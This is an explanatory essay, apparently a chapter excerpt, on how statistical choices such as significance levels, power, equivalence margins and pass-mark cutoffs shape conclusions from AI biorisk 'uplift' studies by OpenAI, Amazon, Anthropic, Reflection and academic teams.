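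A hierarchical model goes further by estimating the effect on each task and the average effect at the same time. It pulls each task's estimate toward the average, and pulls harder when the data are noisy or the tasks seem to have similar effects. In a simple version that treats the tasks as separate experiments, the share of a task's own deviation that survives is

τ² / (τ² + s²),

where τ is how much the true effects vary between tasks and s is the standard error of each estimate. With 25 people per group, s² is 2/25, or 0.08. If τ is 0.2, then τ² is 0.04 and a third of the deviation survives. A task with an observed gain of 0.7 standard deviations, in a study where the average gain is 0.4, would therefore get an estimate of 0.5. If τ were zero, every task would get the average, as in a pooled test. If τ were very large, each task would keep its own estimate.

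In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues named one primary outcome in advance, completing all three core laboratory tasks. They did not correct their four secondary tests, arguing that each task involves a distinct skill and that a correction would be too conservative. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, those with AI did significantly better on one task (p = 0.025). A Bonferroni correction for four tests would have required 0.0125, so the result is significant only if readers accept the argument against correcting.

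The researchers had chosen the primary outcome in advance, but only 9 of the 153 participants achieved it, so the test had little power. They then fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks, with a term for each participant's ability so that one person's five results were not treated as independent. They estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model's assumptions and the data, there is a 95 percent probability that the true value lies in that range. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5 percent.

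The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that few people had completed the tasks, so it carries less weight than a planned one. Five tasks are also too few to estimate well how much the effect varies between them, so the model's assumptions influence the result. The analysis still gives a range of plausible effects and a probability that AI helped, neither of which OpenAI reported for total accuracy.

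## What a non-significant result allows one to conclude

Most readers of OpenAI's study had only the average gains and the words "not statistically significant" to judge by, and many took those words to mean that GPT-4 had made no difference.

### How "not significant" became "no effect"

OpenAI called the gain "not large enough to be conclusive" and wrote that access to the research-only model "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". An online forum post was headlined with the claim that the report "finds no effect", though its author later added a note about Marcus's criticism. Business Insider reported that the boost was not significant enough "to indicate any real increase in risk". The newsletter article *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* went further, describing the added risk as "negligible" and GPT-4 as "no more likely than web search" to help build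 a weapon, even though it listed the gains in both cohorts.

Other reports changed what the numbers measured. OpenAI had scored written answers, but Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, reported "at most" a slight risk. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* turned the experts' 0.88 points into "an 8.8% increase in accuracy", apparently by dividing by the ten points of the scale. Most people would take that to mean that experts with the model did 8.8 percent better than experts without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, list the study's result as a ratio of 1.15, or 15 percent better. If that ratio describes the experts' accuracy, the internet-only group averaged about 5.9. If the graders had used a scale from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, the same answers would have given a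 ratio of 1.18. None of these percentages measures how much more likely an attack becomes.

The same shift happened in academic work. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) first report that OpenAI "found no statistically significant uplift". They conclude overall that access to current models "does not meaningfully increase the risk" of an attack, compared with the internet. They acknowledge the small samples and separately argue, without relying on p-values, that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. But the studies they review could not show that the gain in information was too small to matter.

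Walsh read the same evidence more cautiously in March 2024. He wrote that the OpenAI and RAND findings "should not be considered conclusive" and were more useful as a guide to future research. He noted that the same difference in scores could have been significant with many more participants. If scores on a task have a standard deviation of 2 points, a gain of 0.88 points would be significant with about 100 people per group, even after correcting for 50 tests.

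Walsh also thought "mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy" might overstate the result, because OpenAI had tested access to information rather than threat creation. He doubted that results from one model and one scenario would apply to others. (OpenAI's five tasks in fact each concerned a different agent.) He warned that companies that pay for studies of their own models will appear to have a conflict of interest, while independent researchers may not get access to unreleased versions.

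### What the study could have missed

A model whose true gain is exactly 0.47 standard deviations, the smallest significant gain with 25 people per group, would fail a single test about half the time, since bad luck is as likely as good. Researchers therefore usually ask what true gain they would detect 80 percent of the time. For a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, this minimum detectable effect is roughly

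(1.645 + 0.842) × √(2/25) ≈ 0.70 standard deviations.

The first number is the significance requirement, and the second is the extra margin that raises the chance of detection from 50 to 80 percent. The table's values are slightly larger because they come from the exact t-test. The table also shows the effect detectable with 95 percent power, the level Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for safety studies. The figures in brackets give the effects in points on the accuracy scale, assuming a standard deviation of 2.

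| Tests corrected for | Detectable with 80% power | Detectable with 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 (1.4 points) | 0.94 (1.9 points) |
| 10 | 1.00 (2.0 points) | 1.24 (2.5 points) |
| 50 | 1.17 (2.3 points) | 1.41 (2.8 points) |

If OpenAI corrected for all 50 comparisons, its test would have missed a gain of 1.17 standard deviations on any given task one time in five. A gain of that size would lift an average person above 88 percent of the internet-only group.

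The pass counts were even less sensitive. On the formulation task, 4 percent of experts, or one in 25, reached the cutoff without the model. Even without a correction, Barnard's test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference from that rate only if about 30 percent, or seven or eight in 25, reached it with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety researcher. A study of this size would miss a fivefold rise, from 4 to 20 percent, more than half the time.

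(Their example makes more sense for pass rates than for averages. On a scale that stops at 10, no model can multiply an average by five unless people without it score 2 or less.)

### How much a null result should change a reader's mind

Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a conventional p-value can never support the claim that a model has no effect. *Statistical significance and its critics*, a defense of significance testing, agrees, but argues that researchers should correct the misreading of non-significant results as evidence of no effect instead of abandoning the tests.

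A non-significant result from a study with high power is evidence against a real gain. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to raise scores by half a standard deviation or to have no effect, and a study with 95 percent power at the 0.05 level then finds no significant difference. Such a study would miss a real gain 5 percent of the time and would correctly find nothing 95 percent of the time if the model were useless, so the reader should now put the chance of a real gain at about 5 percent. With 25 people per group and one test, power is 54 percent and the chance falls only to 33 percent. After a correction for 50 tests, power is 8 percent and the chance falls from 50 to 48 percent, so the reader has learned almost nothing.

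Tests of a model's outputs have the same problem, and finding no harmful answers shows less when the harm is rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers 520 prompts that produce no harmful answer, and compares a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 with a rate half that. The result is 0.77 times as probable at the higher rate as at the lower one, so a reader who began with even odds between the two would now give the higher rate a 44 percent chance.

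These calculations use only the verdict "not significant", but the scores contain more information and can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose the experts gained 0.88 points on one task, with a standard deviation of 2. The p-value is 0.06, which is not significant even without a correction. Yet that gain is about 3.3 times as probable if the model truly adds half a standard deviation as if it adds nothing. A reader who started at 50 percent should therefore go up to 77 percent, whereas using the verdict alone would lower the figure to 33 percent.

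*Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research* illustrates this with a hypothetical study that researchers repeat with the same result each time. Four repetitions of the 0.88-point gain would have a combined p-value of about 0.001, although none would be significant alone. They could not together be strong evidence of an effect if each were evidence that there was none.

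This happens in medicine too. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* reanalyzes 130 "negative" trials. Of the 113 main outcomes reported as ratios, 23 had a probability above 90 percent that the treatment was better than the control, and 20 still did when the analysis started from a heavily skeptical assumption. Only 3 of the 56 outcomes reported as differences reached 90 percent, so most of the negative trials did not give strong evidence of a benefit.

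### What "no meaningful uplift" would require

An experiment can show that an effect is smaller than some amount that matters, though not that it is exactly zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual method. Researchers choose a margin before they collect data, such as 0.9 points on the accuracy scale. They then calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for the gain. If the whole interval lies between −0.9 and 0.9, they can reject any effect larger than the margin, with at most a 5 percent risk of doing so wrongly. In a misuse study only the upper limit matters, because the concern is whether the model makes attackers better at planning.

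OpenAI set no margin and wrote that nobody yet knew how much added access to information would be dangerous. An illustrative margin is 0.9 points, based on Gupta and colleagues' later requirement of 10 percent of the scale. If we again assume that scores on each task have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.3 between tasks, the 90 percent intervals for a person's average over the five tasks are roughly as follows.

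| Cohort | Average gain | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, research-only GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.25 to 1.51 |
| Students, standard GPT-4 | 0.25 | −0.38 to 0.88 |

The experts' interval extends far past 0.9, so their results could support a claim of no meaningful uplift only if a gain of 1.5 points were harmless. The students' interval falls just within the 0.9 margin. If OpenAI had chosen this margin in advance, it might have been able to claim that the standard model gave students no gain as large as 0.9 points. With a standard deviation of 2.5, though, the upper limit of the students' interval would be 1.04 and the claim would fail.

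A study doesn't have to be very large to support such a claim. If a model truly gave no help, a study with about 28 people per group would have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a 0.9-point gain in the five-task average, and OpenAI had 25 per group. Smaller margins require many more people. By Lakens's figures, a two-sided test with the same power needs 70 people per group for a margin of half a standard deviation and 429 for a fifth of one.

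When researchers have no practical reason to pick a particular margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that their sample can reliably detect. This may be reasonable in psychology, but it would be a bad rule for AI developers, because the fewer people a company recruited, the larger the uplift it could dismiss as negligible. The margin has to come from a judgment about how much uplift would be dangerous, preferably made by someone other than the developer.

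*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* concludes that formal hypothesis testing and the pursuit of statistical power do not make sense for uplift studies, because regulators and designers are not currently using them to make a single go-or-no-go decision. It favors a detailed description of how AI helps or hinders people. Had OpenAI reported its results this way, it would not have needed the word "significant". But a developer still has to decide whether to release a model, and a description does not establish how much help is too much.

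### Which mistake to guard against

OpenAI wrote that false negatives in this field are "potentially much more costly than false positives", because a tripwire that misses real dangers is unreliable. Yet it applied a Bonferroni correction, which reduced false positives but increased false negatives. *Optimal alpha reduces error rates in gene expression studies* notes that anyone who makes such a correction implicitly treats false positives as the more serious error. OpenAI acknowledged the tension and asked for better methods, but its headline finding still relied on the correction.

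Vaccaro and colleagues would reverse the usual priority of avoiding false positives over missed effects. They want higher power, lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, corrected and uncorrected p-values reported side by side, and an equivalence test before anyone calls a model safe. By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives in a young field can set bad precedents. It also recommends equivalence tests and practical thresholds set in advance.

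A warning test that responds to noise soon becomes useless. Suppose one model in ten raises scores by half a standard deviation and the other nine do nothing. With 25 people per group and a significance level of 0.05, the test would catch 54 percent of the models that raise scores, and about 55 percent of its alarms would be real. At a level of 0.20, it would catch 82 percent of those models, but fewer than a third of its alarms would be real. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may ignore the next alarm. False alarms can also delay useful products, and *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* complains that unfounded fears slow down valuable work.

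The harm from a false alarm depends on what the developer does next. OpenAI meant its tripwire to prompt further testing, so the main consequence would have been another study. That is much less disruptive than withdrawing a model, which justifies using a more sensitive test.

Anthropic went further in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had. It had not determined that the model needed them, but it "could not rule out the need". *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy allows it to err on the side of caution, and that it may relax the safeguards if further tests show that the model is below the threshold. This reverses the burden of proof, much as an equivalence test does, so a non-significant gain from a small study would not be enough to remove the safeguards.

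### Setting the significance level from the costs

Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, argue that researchers should choose the significance level for each study by weighing false positives against false negatives. They ask whether natural resource companies should be encouraged to run small environmental studies that could detect only extreme damage. With the level fixed at 0.05, a company that wants a reassuring result can make one more likely by collecting less data, and so can an AI developer.

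Aisbett (2024), in *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels*, gives the expected cost of errors as

C₀ × (1 − P) × α + C₁ × P × β.

C₀ is the cost of a false alarm and C₁ the cost of a miss. P is the share of models that are dangerous, α is the significance level, and β is the chance of missing a dangerous model at that level.

Take the same example, in which one model in ten is dangerous, and let a miss cost ten times as much as a false alarm. At the 0.05 level, a study with 25 people per group misses 46 percent of dangerous models, so the expected cost per model is

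1 × 0.9 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.46 ≈ 0.5.

The loss falls to about 0.36 at a significance level of 0.20. It rises to 0.92 at 0.001, the level after correcting for 50 tests. A developer that skipped the study and treated every model as dangerous would have a loss of 0.9, slightly less than with the corrected test.

The next table shows the level with the lowest expected cost.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Best level, 25 per group | Dangerous models missed | Best level, 100 per group | Dangerous models missed |
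|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.02 | 64% | 0.008 | 13% |
| 10 times | 0.20 | 17% | 0.04 | 4% |
| 100 times | 0.68 | 1% | 0.14 | 1% |

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the best significance level for the larger study is close to the 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends. That strict level suits a scientific claim that others can correct later. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the small study should flag about two thirds of harmless models, because it provides too little evidence to outweigh the fear of a catastrophe. Recruiting more people helps far more than adjusting the level.

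The table depends on the share of models that are dangerous and the harm from a miss, and nobody has good estimates of either. Doubling one has almost the same effect as doubling the other. The table also depends on how "dangerous" is defined, and the half a standard deviation used here is only an example. Aisbett shows that a significance level that is nearly optimal under one set of assumptions can perform badly under another, and proposes testing at several levels, each tied to a different action. A developer might commit in advance to running a larger study if the p-value is below 0.20, adding safeguards if it is below 0.05, and delaying release if it is below 0.005. Under that plan, a p-value of 0.06 would lead to the larger study instead of a headline about no effect.

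## Later studies that report both a pass rate and a graded score

Since OpenAI's study, other researchers have run uplift studies that report both a pass rate and a graded score for the same people, so readers can compare the two and see what a cutoff does to real data. Some of these studies also set a decision threshold, the size of result at which a developer treats the risk as raised. This threshold turns a whole study into a pass or a fail, as a cutoff does with a single plan.

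### Behind on completion, ahead at nearly every step

Pass rates and graded scores disagree most in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a laboratory trial with 153 novices. The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Hong and colleagues randomly gave 77 of them the internet and the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 only the internet. Staff who did not know who had used AI measured participants' samples with laboratory instruments, and no expert scored a plan. The results therefore don't depend on a grader's judgment, although the researchers still had to decide what measurement counted as success.

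Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62, p = 0.759). These figures alone give no reason to think that the models helped.

But the researchers also divided four of the five tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group reached each step. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. Ordinal regression, which estimates one effect across all the steps of a task, gave an 81 to 96 percent probability that AI access helped, depending on the task.

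A p-value of 0.759 and a probability of 96 percent are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. When a model starts from weak assumptions, as this one did, the probability that an effect is positive is roughly one minus the one-sided p-value. The strongest of the four results therefore corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.04, and the weakest to about 0.19. None would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tasks. The steps give moderate evidence that AI helped, while the pass rate gives very little evidence either way.

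The lead at 21 of 22 steps is also weaker evidence than it looks. Everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. Four of the steps are participants' own reports that they had started a task, and another three are requests for materials, whether or not they were the right ones. On the molecular cloning task, people with AI made progress by sending their first requests sooner, but they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as everyone else.

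An early lead could also carry over from one task to another. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and 53 people with AI and 42 without it succeeded at cell culture. Of these, 14 people with AI (18 percent of their original group) and 9 without it (12 percent) succeeded at virus production, a ratio of 1.5. Among only those who had succeeded at cell culture, the rates were 26 and 21 percent, a ratio of 1.2. The second comparison doesn't compare randomly assigned groups, but it suggests that much of the lead in virus production began in the earlier task.

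The analysis of steps was exploratory, and the researchers used it because the pass rate provided so little information. They had planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. Far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had assumed, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of completion.

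Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. If so, a lead at the earlier steps is an early sign of uplift that would have appeared in the pass rate with more time. But if most people get stuck at the last step however quickly they reach it, that lead matters much less. The trial stopped after eight weeks, so its results cannot show which is true.

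### Two pass marks for each task

The researchers had also chosen an intermediate milestone for each task in advance. The table gives the number of people who reached each milestone, calculated from the published percentages and ratios.

| Task | Milestone, internet only (of 76) | Milestone, with AI (of 77) | Risk ratio | Success, internet only (of 76) | Success, with AI (of 77) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
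| Cell culture | 49 | 58 | 1.2 | 42 | 53 | 1.2 |
| Molecular cloning | 18 | 22 | 1.2 | 14 | 12 | 0.8 |
| Virus production | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 9 | 14 | 1.5 |
| RNA quantification | 7 | 14 | 2.0 | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |

Cell culture is the only case where the choice between measuring the milestone and measuring full success makes no difference. For molecular cloning, AI appears to help at the milestone but hurt at full success. The result reverses because 10 people with AI reached the milestone and got no further, compared with 4 people without AI. The conclusion of the stroke trial ECASS II similarly depended on which of two cutoffs was used, because of the patients who fell between them.

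The reversal may have occurred because the models helped people get close without helping them get everything right. The milestone required one nearly correct product and success required two perfect ones, and the models often gave wrong details on this task. But none of the differences in the table is statistically significant, so chance could also explain the reversal.

The virus production results are odder, because more people with AI achieved full success (14) than reached the milestone (10), even though an intermediate goal should be easier than the final one. The two outcomes used different measurements, and after the trial ended, the researchers lowered the yield required for success to a fifth of the original level. They explained that participants had received too little material to reach the original level, and they matched the new level to what their own staff could achieve.

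The researchers made this change before they learned which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen a level to favor either group. But the change affected the main result, because virus production was one of the three core tasks. It also shows that experts can easily misjudge a reasonable pass mark, even for a physical quantity they can check against their own work. OpenAI had no such check on whether a score of 8 was the right threshold for concern.

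The trial is indirect evidence about plan scores because it tested practical skill on separate, harmless tasks, whereas OpenAI's graders scored written answers. But the choice of cutoff affects the result in both cases. In the trial, the same 153 people appear to gain, lose or stay level depending on the task and where the researchers set the cutoff.

### Ten volunteers and three ways to count success

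A much smaller study gives three different ratios for a single task. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience. Five had the internet, and the other five had the internet and ChatGPT o1. The task took three days, with each day's work depending on the day before, and everyone could make two attempts. At the end, the researchers used an instrument to check whether the participants had made the intended product.

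| What counts as a pass | Internet only (of 5) | With AI (of 5) | Risk ratio | One-sided p-value (Fisher's test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing on the first attempt | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.26 |
| Finishing within two attempts | 3 | 4 | 1.3 | 0.50 |
| Product confirmed by the instrument | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.50 |

All three definitions are reasonable. The first suits an attacker who has only one chance, and the last is closest to real success. Depending on the definition, a headline could report that AI tripled the success rate or that it helped one extra person. Experts gave brief guidance to anyone who got stuck, which probably raised the pass rates and may have hidden some of the difference between the groups.

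Romero-Severson and colleagues argue against reducing such a study to "a single binary inference" about whether uplift occurred. They write that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that the outcome is too hard to measure. They would rather divide the procedure into segments and record what happens in each, including the number and type of mistakes and whether the person finished on time. Each participant would attempt every segment, even after failing the one before.

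That last recommendation would fix a weakness in two studies already discussed. OpenAI's graders gave no credit for later steps that depended on a missing one, and Hong and colleagues let only people who had succeeded at cell culture go on to virus production. In both cases, an early failure hid what the person could have done later. With independent segments, researchers could find out which obstacles a model removes.

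Watching people work can reveal things that neither a pass rate nor an average score would. In early trials with a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice, the model often told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Based on such observations, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that developers might limit misuse by having models refuse to explain how to operate common biology equipment.

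They accept that pass or fail may be the right measure for an unskilled attacker who works alone and only needs to complete a procedure. If the attacker needs a certain quantity of something, the amount produced is a better measure. The researchers therefore need to describe the threat before they choose the measure.

They also recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any help from the model stands out. This advice is harder to follow, because a very hard task shows uplift in the pass rate only if the model enables many people to complete it. The trial by Hong and colleagues used a task nearly this hard, and its pass rate was uninformative as a result.

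The main objection is still that somebody has to make a decision, and by 2026 at least one developer was using an uplift study to decide what it had to fix before releasing a model.

### A rule for the whole study

That developer was Amazon. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, asked people with limited technical training to write plans in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. They report 527 participants, though the group sizes in their results add up to 531. In each domain, one group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Another group never had the model, and a third had it from the start.

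This design compares plans that people wrote from scratch with the model to plans that people wrote without it. It also compares the first group's revised plans to their originals. The experts who scored the plans did not know which ones involved the model.

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if, on at least one measure, the gain in both comparisons was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and was at least 10 percent of the measure's range.

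Only the radiological domain qualified. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of revised plans but not their technical side.

The rule compares averages, so a plan does not have to reach any particular score. Many of the measures are experts' estimates, from 0 to 100 percent, of the chance that some part of a plan would succeed. With OpenAI's accuracy score, by contrast, nobody knows how much each additional point raises the chance of success. If the experts' estimates are right, their average is the expected share of plans that would succeed, and the researchers need no cutoff. But nobody can test the estimates, because nobody can carry out the plans.

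The study also included a pass-or-fail measure, which gave a very different result. Experts rated the instructions behind each AI-assisted plan on a four-point scale, from far short of expert level to beyond it. The researchers counted ratings in the top two categories as expert level and set the decision threshold at 10 percent of the ratings.

| Domain | Rated expert level or better | Above the 10 percent line? | Material uplift? |
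|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | Yes | No |
| Biological | 19% | Yes | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | Yes | No |

By the expert-level rating, the chemical and radiological domains look equally worrying, and all four domains exceed the line. But the experts applied this rating only to work done with the model, so the percentages show how good the instructions were but don't measure how much the model added to what people could find online. Gupta and colleagues describe expert-level instruction as something the model could do in every domain rather than a way to tell the domains apart. Most of the disagreement in the table probably comes from the missing comparison rather than the cutoff, since averaging the full four-point ratings would not have supplied one.

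The main rule also has weaknesses. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the gain from revision includes any improvement people would have made anyway with a second day of work. Requiring the other comparison to agree reduces this problem. The size condition also applies to the observed gain, which varies by chance. A model whose true gain is exactly 10 percent of the range would fall short in each comparison about half the time, so it would fail the rule on any one measure at least half the time. However, a domain needs to succeed on only one of many measures, which makes the rule easier to meet.

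In OpenAI's study, the experts' average gain of 0.88 points was just short of the 0.9 the rule requires. The 25 experts with GPT-4 wrote 125 plans, so about three more points in total would have closed the gap. Gupta and colleagues also apply their rule to each stage of a plan separately, which can change the verdict. Unless the gains on OpenAI's five tasks were nearly identical, at least one was above 0.9, so GPT-4 probably met the size condition on at least one task. It would still have failed the rule, because no task's gain was statistically significant after correction and OpenAI had no comparison of revised plans.

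In response, Amazon added training data aimed at the weaknesses the study had found, updated its content filters and tested the model again. The model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is good evidence of improvement if the second test was as large as the first. But exceeding a threshold requires a statistically significant result, so falling below it does not by itself show that the remaining uplift is small.

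### A ratio of 1.97 and a threshold of 2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a trial in which people with PhD-level expertise wrote a detailed laboratory protocol, some with the model and some with only the internet. The company registered two decision thresholds in advance. It would treat the result as an important signal if the average score with the model was more than twice the internet-only average, or if protocols written with the model averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18.

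The ratio was 1.97 and the average number of critical failures was 5.8, so the model crossed neither threshold. The next table compares it with two earlier models. Each internet-only average is the model's average divided by its reported ratio.

| Model | Average with the model | Internet-only average | Ratio | Gain as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 10% |
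| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 33% |

Opus 4.5 would have reached a ratio of 2 if its users had averaged about 0.68 instead of 0.668. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. For example, if each group had ten people and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95 percent interval for the ratio would be roughly 1.4 to 2.7.

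The ratio also understates the model's improvement. It rose only from 1.82 with Opus 4 to 1.97 with Opus 4.5, while the gain in points grew by almost half. The internet-only group did better in the later trial, perhaps because both groups had four days instead of two, and a higher starting score is harder to double.

Opus 4.5's gain of 33 percent of the scale is more than three times Gupta and colleagues' threshold but falls short of Anthropic's. The two companies tested different people on different tasks, so neither threshold is necessarily wrong. But readers can learn little from a statement that a model "did not exceed the threshold for uplift" unless they know what the threshold was.

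Anthropic remained cautious after the near miss. It wrote that the model was "meaningfully more helpful to participants than previous models" and that ruling out its next risk level was less clear than it would have liked. It also called the thresholds highly conservative, because even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable. In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 repeated that confidently ruling out the next level was getting harder.

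### Fewer failures but no complete protocol

If one critical failure ruins a protocol, the obvious pass mark is zero critical failures. The pass rate can then stay at zero for a long time while the models improve. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that people with that model averaged 4.3 critical failures and produced no complete protocol. Another unofficial summary, *Claude Mythos Preview*, reports that people with only the internet averaged 11.6. People with the model averaged nearly two thirds fewer failures, but their pass rate was still zero.

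Suppose each of the 18 possible failures is equally likely and independent of the others. With an average of 5.8 failures, about one protocol in 1,100 would have none. With an average of 4.3, about one in 140 would, and with an average of 2, one in eight. A trial with a few dozen people would therefore probably record no passes until the model was already very good, and then several within one or two model generations. Real failures tend to cluster in the weaker protocols, so the first complete one might appear sooner, but a developer that watched only the pass rate would still get little warning.

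The average number of failures is also imprecise. The two summaries give 6.6 and 6.5 failures for Opus 4.6, more than the 5.8 Anthropic had reported for the older Opus 4.5. Either the newer model was less helpful on this task, or chance or differences in participants can change a trial's average by at least that much. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, below the decision threshold of 4.5 that Anthropic had set for Opus 4.5. But that margin of 0.2 is small compared with the differences between the Opus results, and Anthropic had warned that it might change the threshold.

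In making its decision, Anthropic also considered a trial it ran on planning for catastrophic scenarios. According to *Section 2*, no plan in that trial was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Because this result combines two cutoffs, the count of zero does not show how many plans met one of them or came close to both. Experts also said Mythos Preview had more general weaknesses, including a tendency to over-engineer and difficulty telling feasible plans from infeasible ones.

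Anthropic again judged that the later Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, although its explanation described a much more capable model. It called the decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly uplift attackers who already had ample resources.

### Partial credit and weighted checklists

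In the examples so far, strict pass marks mostly hid improvement, but they can also make it look larger. Zhang and colleagues gave novices questions with 4 to 10 statements and asked them to select every correct one. The researchers scored each answer in two ways. Under the strict score, an answer was right only if it matched the key exactly. The graded score gave partial credit based on how many selections a person would have to add or remove to correct the answer.

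People with AI did better on both measures, on all three tests of this type and every time the researchers checked. On one test, the share of exactly correct answers rose about fourfold, from 10.4 to 41.3 percent. A modest improvement on each statement is enough to produce such a jump. If every question had six statements and people judged each one independently, the chance of getting a single statement right would have to rise only from about 69 to 86 percent, and the average number of mistakes per question would fall from 1.9 to 0.8. These figures all describe the same improvement, but it sounds much larger when reported as a fourfold rise in accuracy than as about one fewer mistake per question.

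The study's headline ratio of 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, since overall accuracy increased by a factor of about 3.5, from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent. Only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with AI and without it, so their many answers were not independent. Still, the two measures agree, which shows that all-or-nothing scoring did not create the benefit of AI on these questions.

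Researchers can also build a graded score from many small pass-or-fail judgments. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of Beam, an AI model whose weights the company planned to publish. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan, half of them with Beam and half with Kimi K3, an existing open model. An expert passed or failed each plan on 14 indicators, which specialists had weighted by importance. The indicators made up 80 percent of the final score, and the other 20 percent depended on how far the plan got through the required sequence.

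A checklist like this can separate a plan that gets half of the indicators right from one that gets none, which a single cutoff may not do, but only if the items are easy enough for some participants to pass. Here it made little difference because eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total. The second-highest score, about 10, also came from the Kimi K3 group. If the choice of model made no difference, the two highest scorers would still both be in that group about 24 percent of the time.

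The weights add further uncertainty because they determine how much each failure affects the score. Reflection says that a client can change them to emphasize either individual indicators or progress through the sequence. The specialists also left several key indicators out of the checklist to keep it from becoming a source of dangerous information, so a plan could have received a perfect score and still been incomplete.

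Reflection concluded that neither model gives material uplift to novices. The low scores suggest that most people like the participants could not write a good plan in five hours with either model. But the trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift as other studies define it. With ten people per group, it could also easily have missed the effect of a model that helps one novice in twenty.
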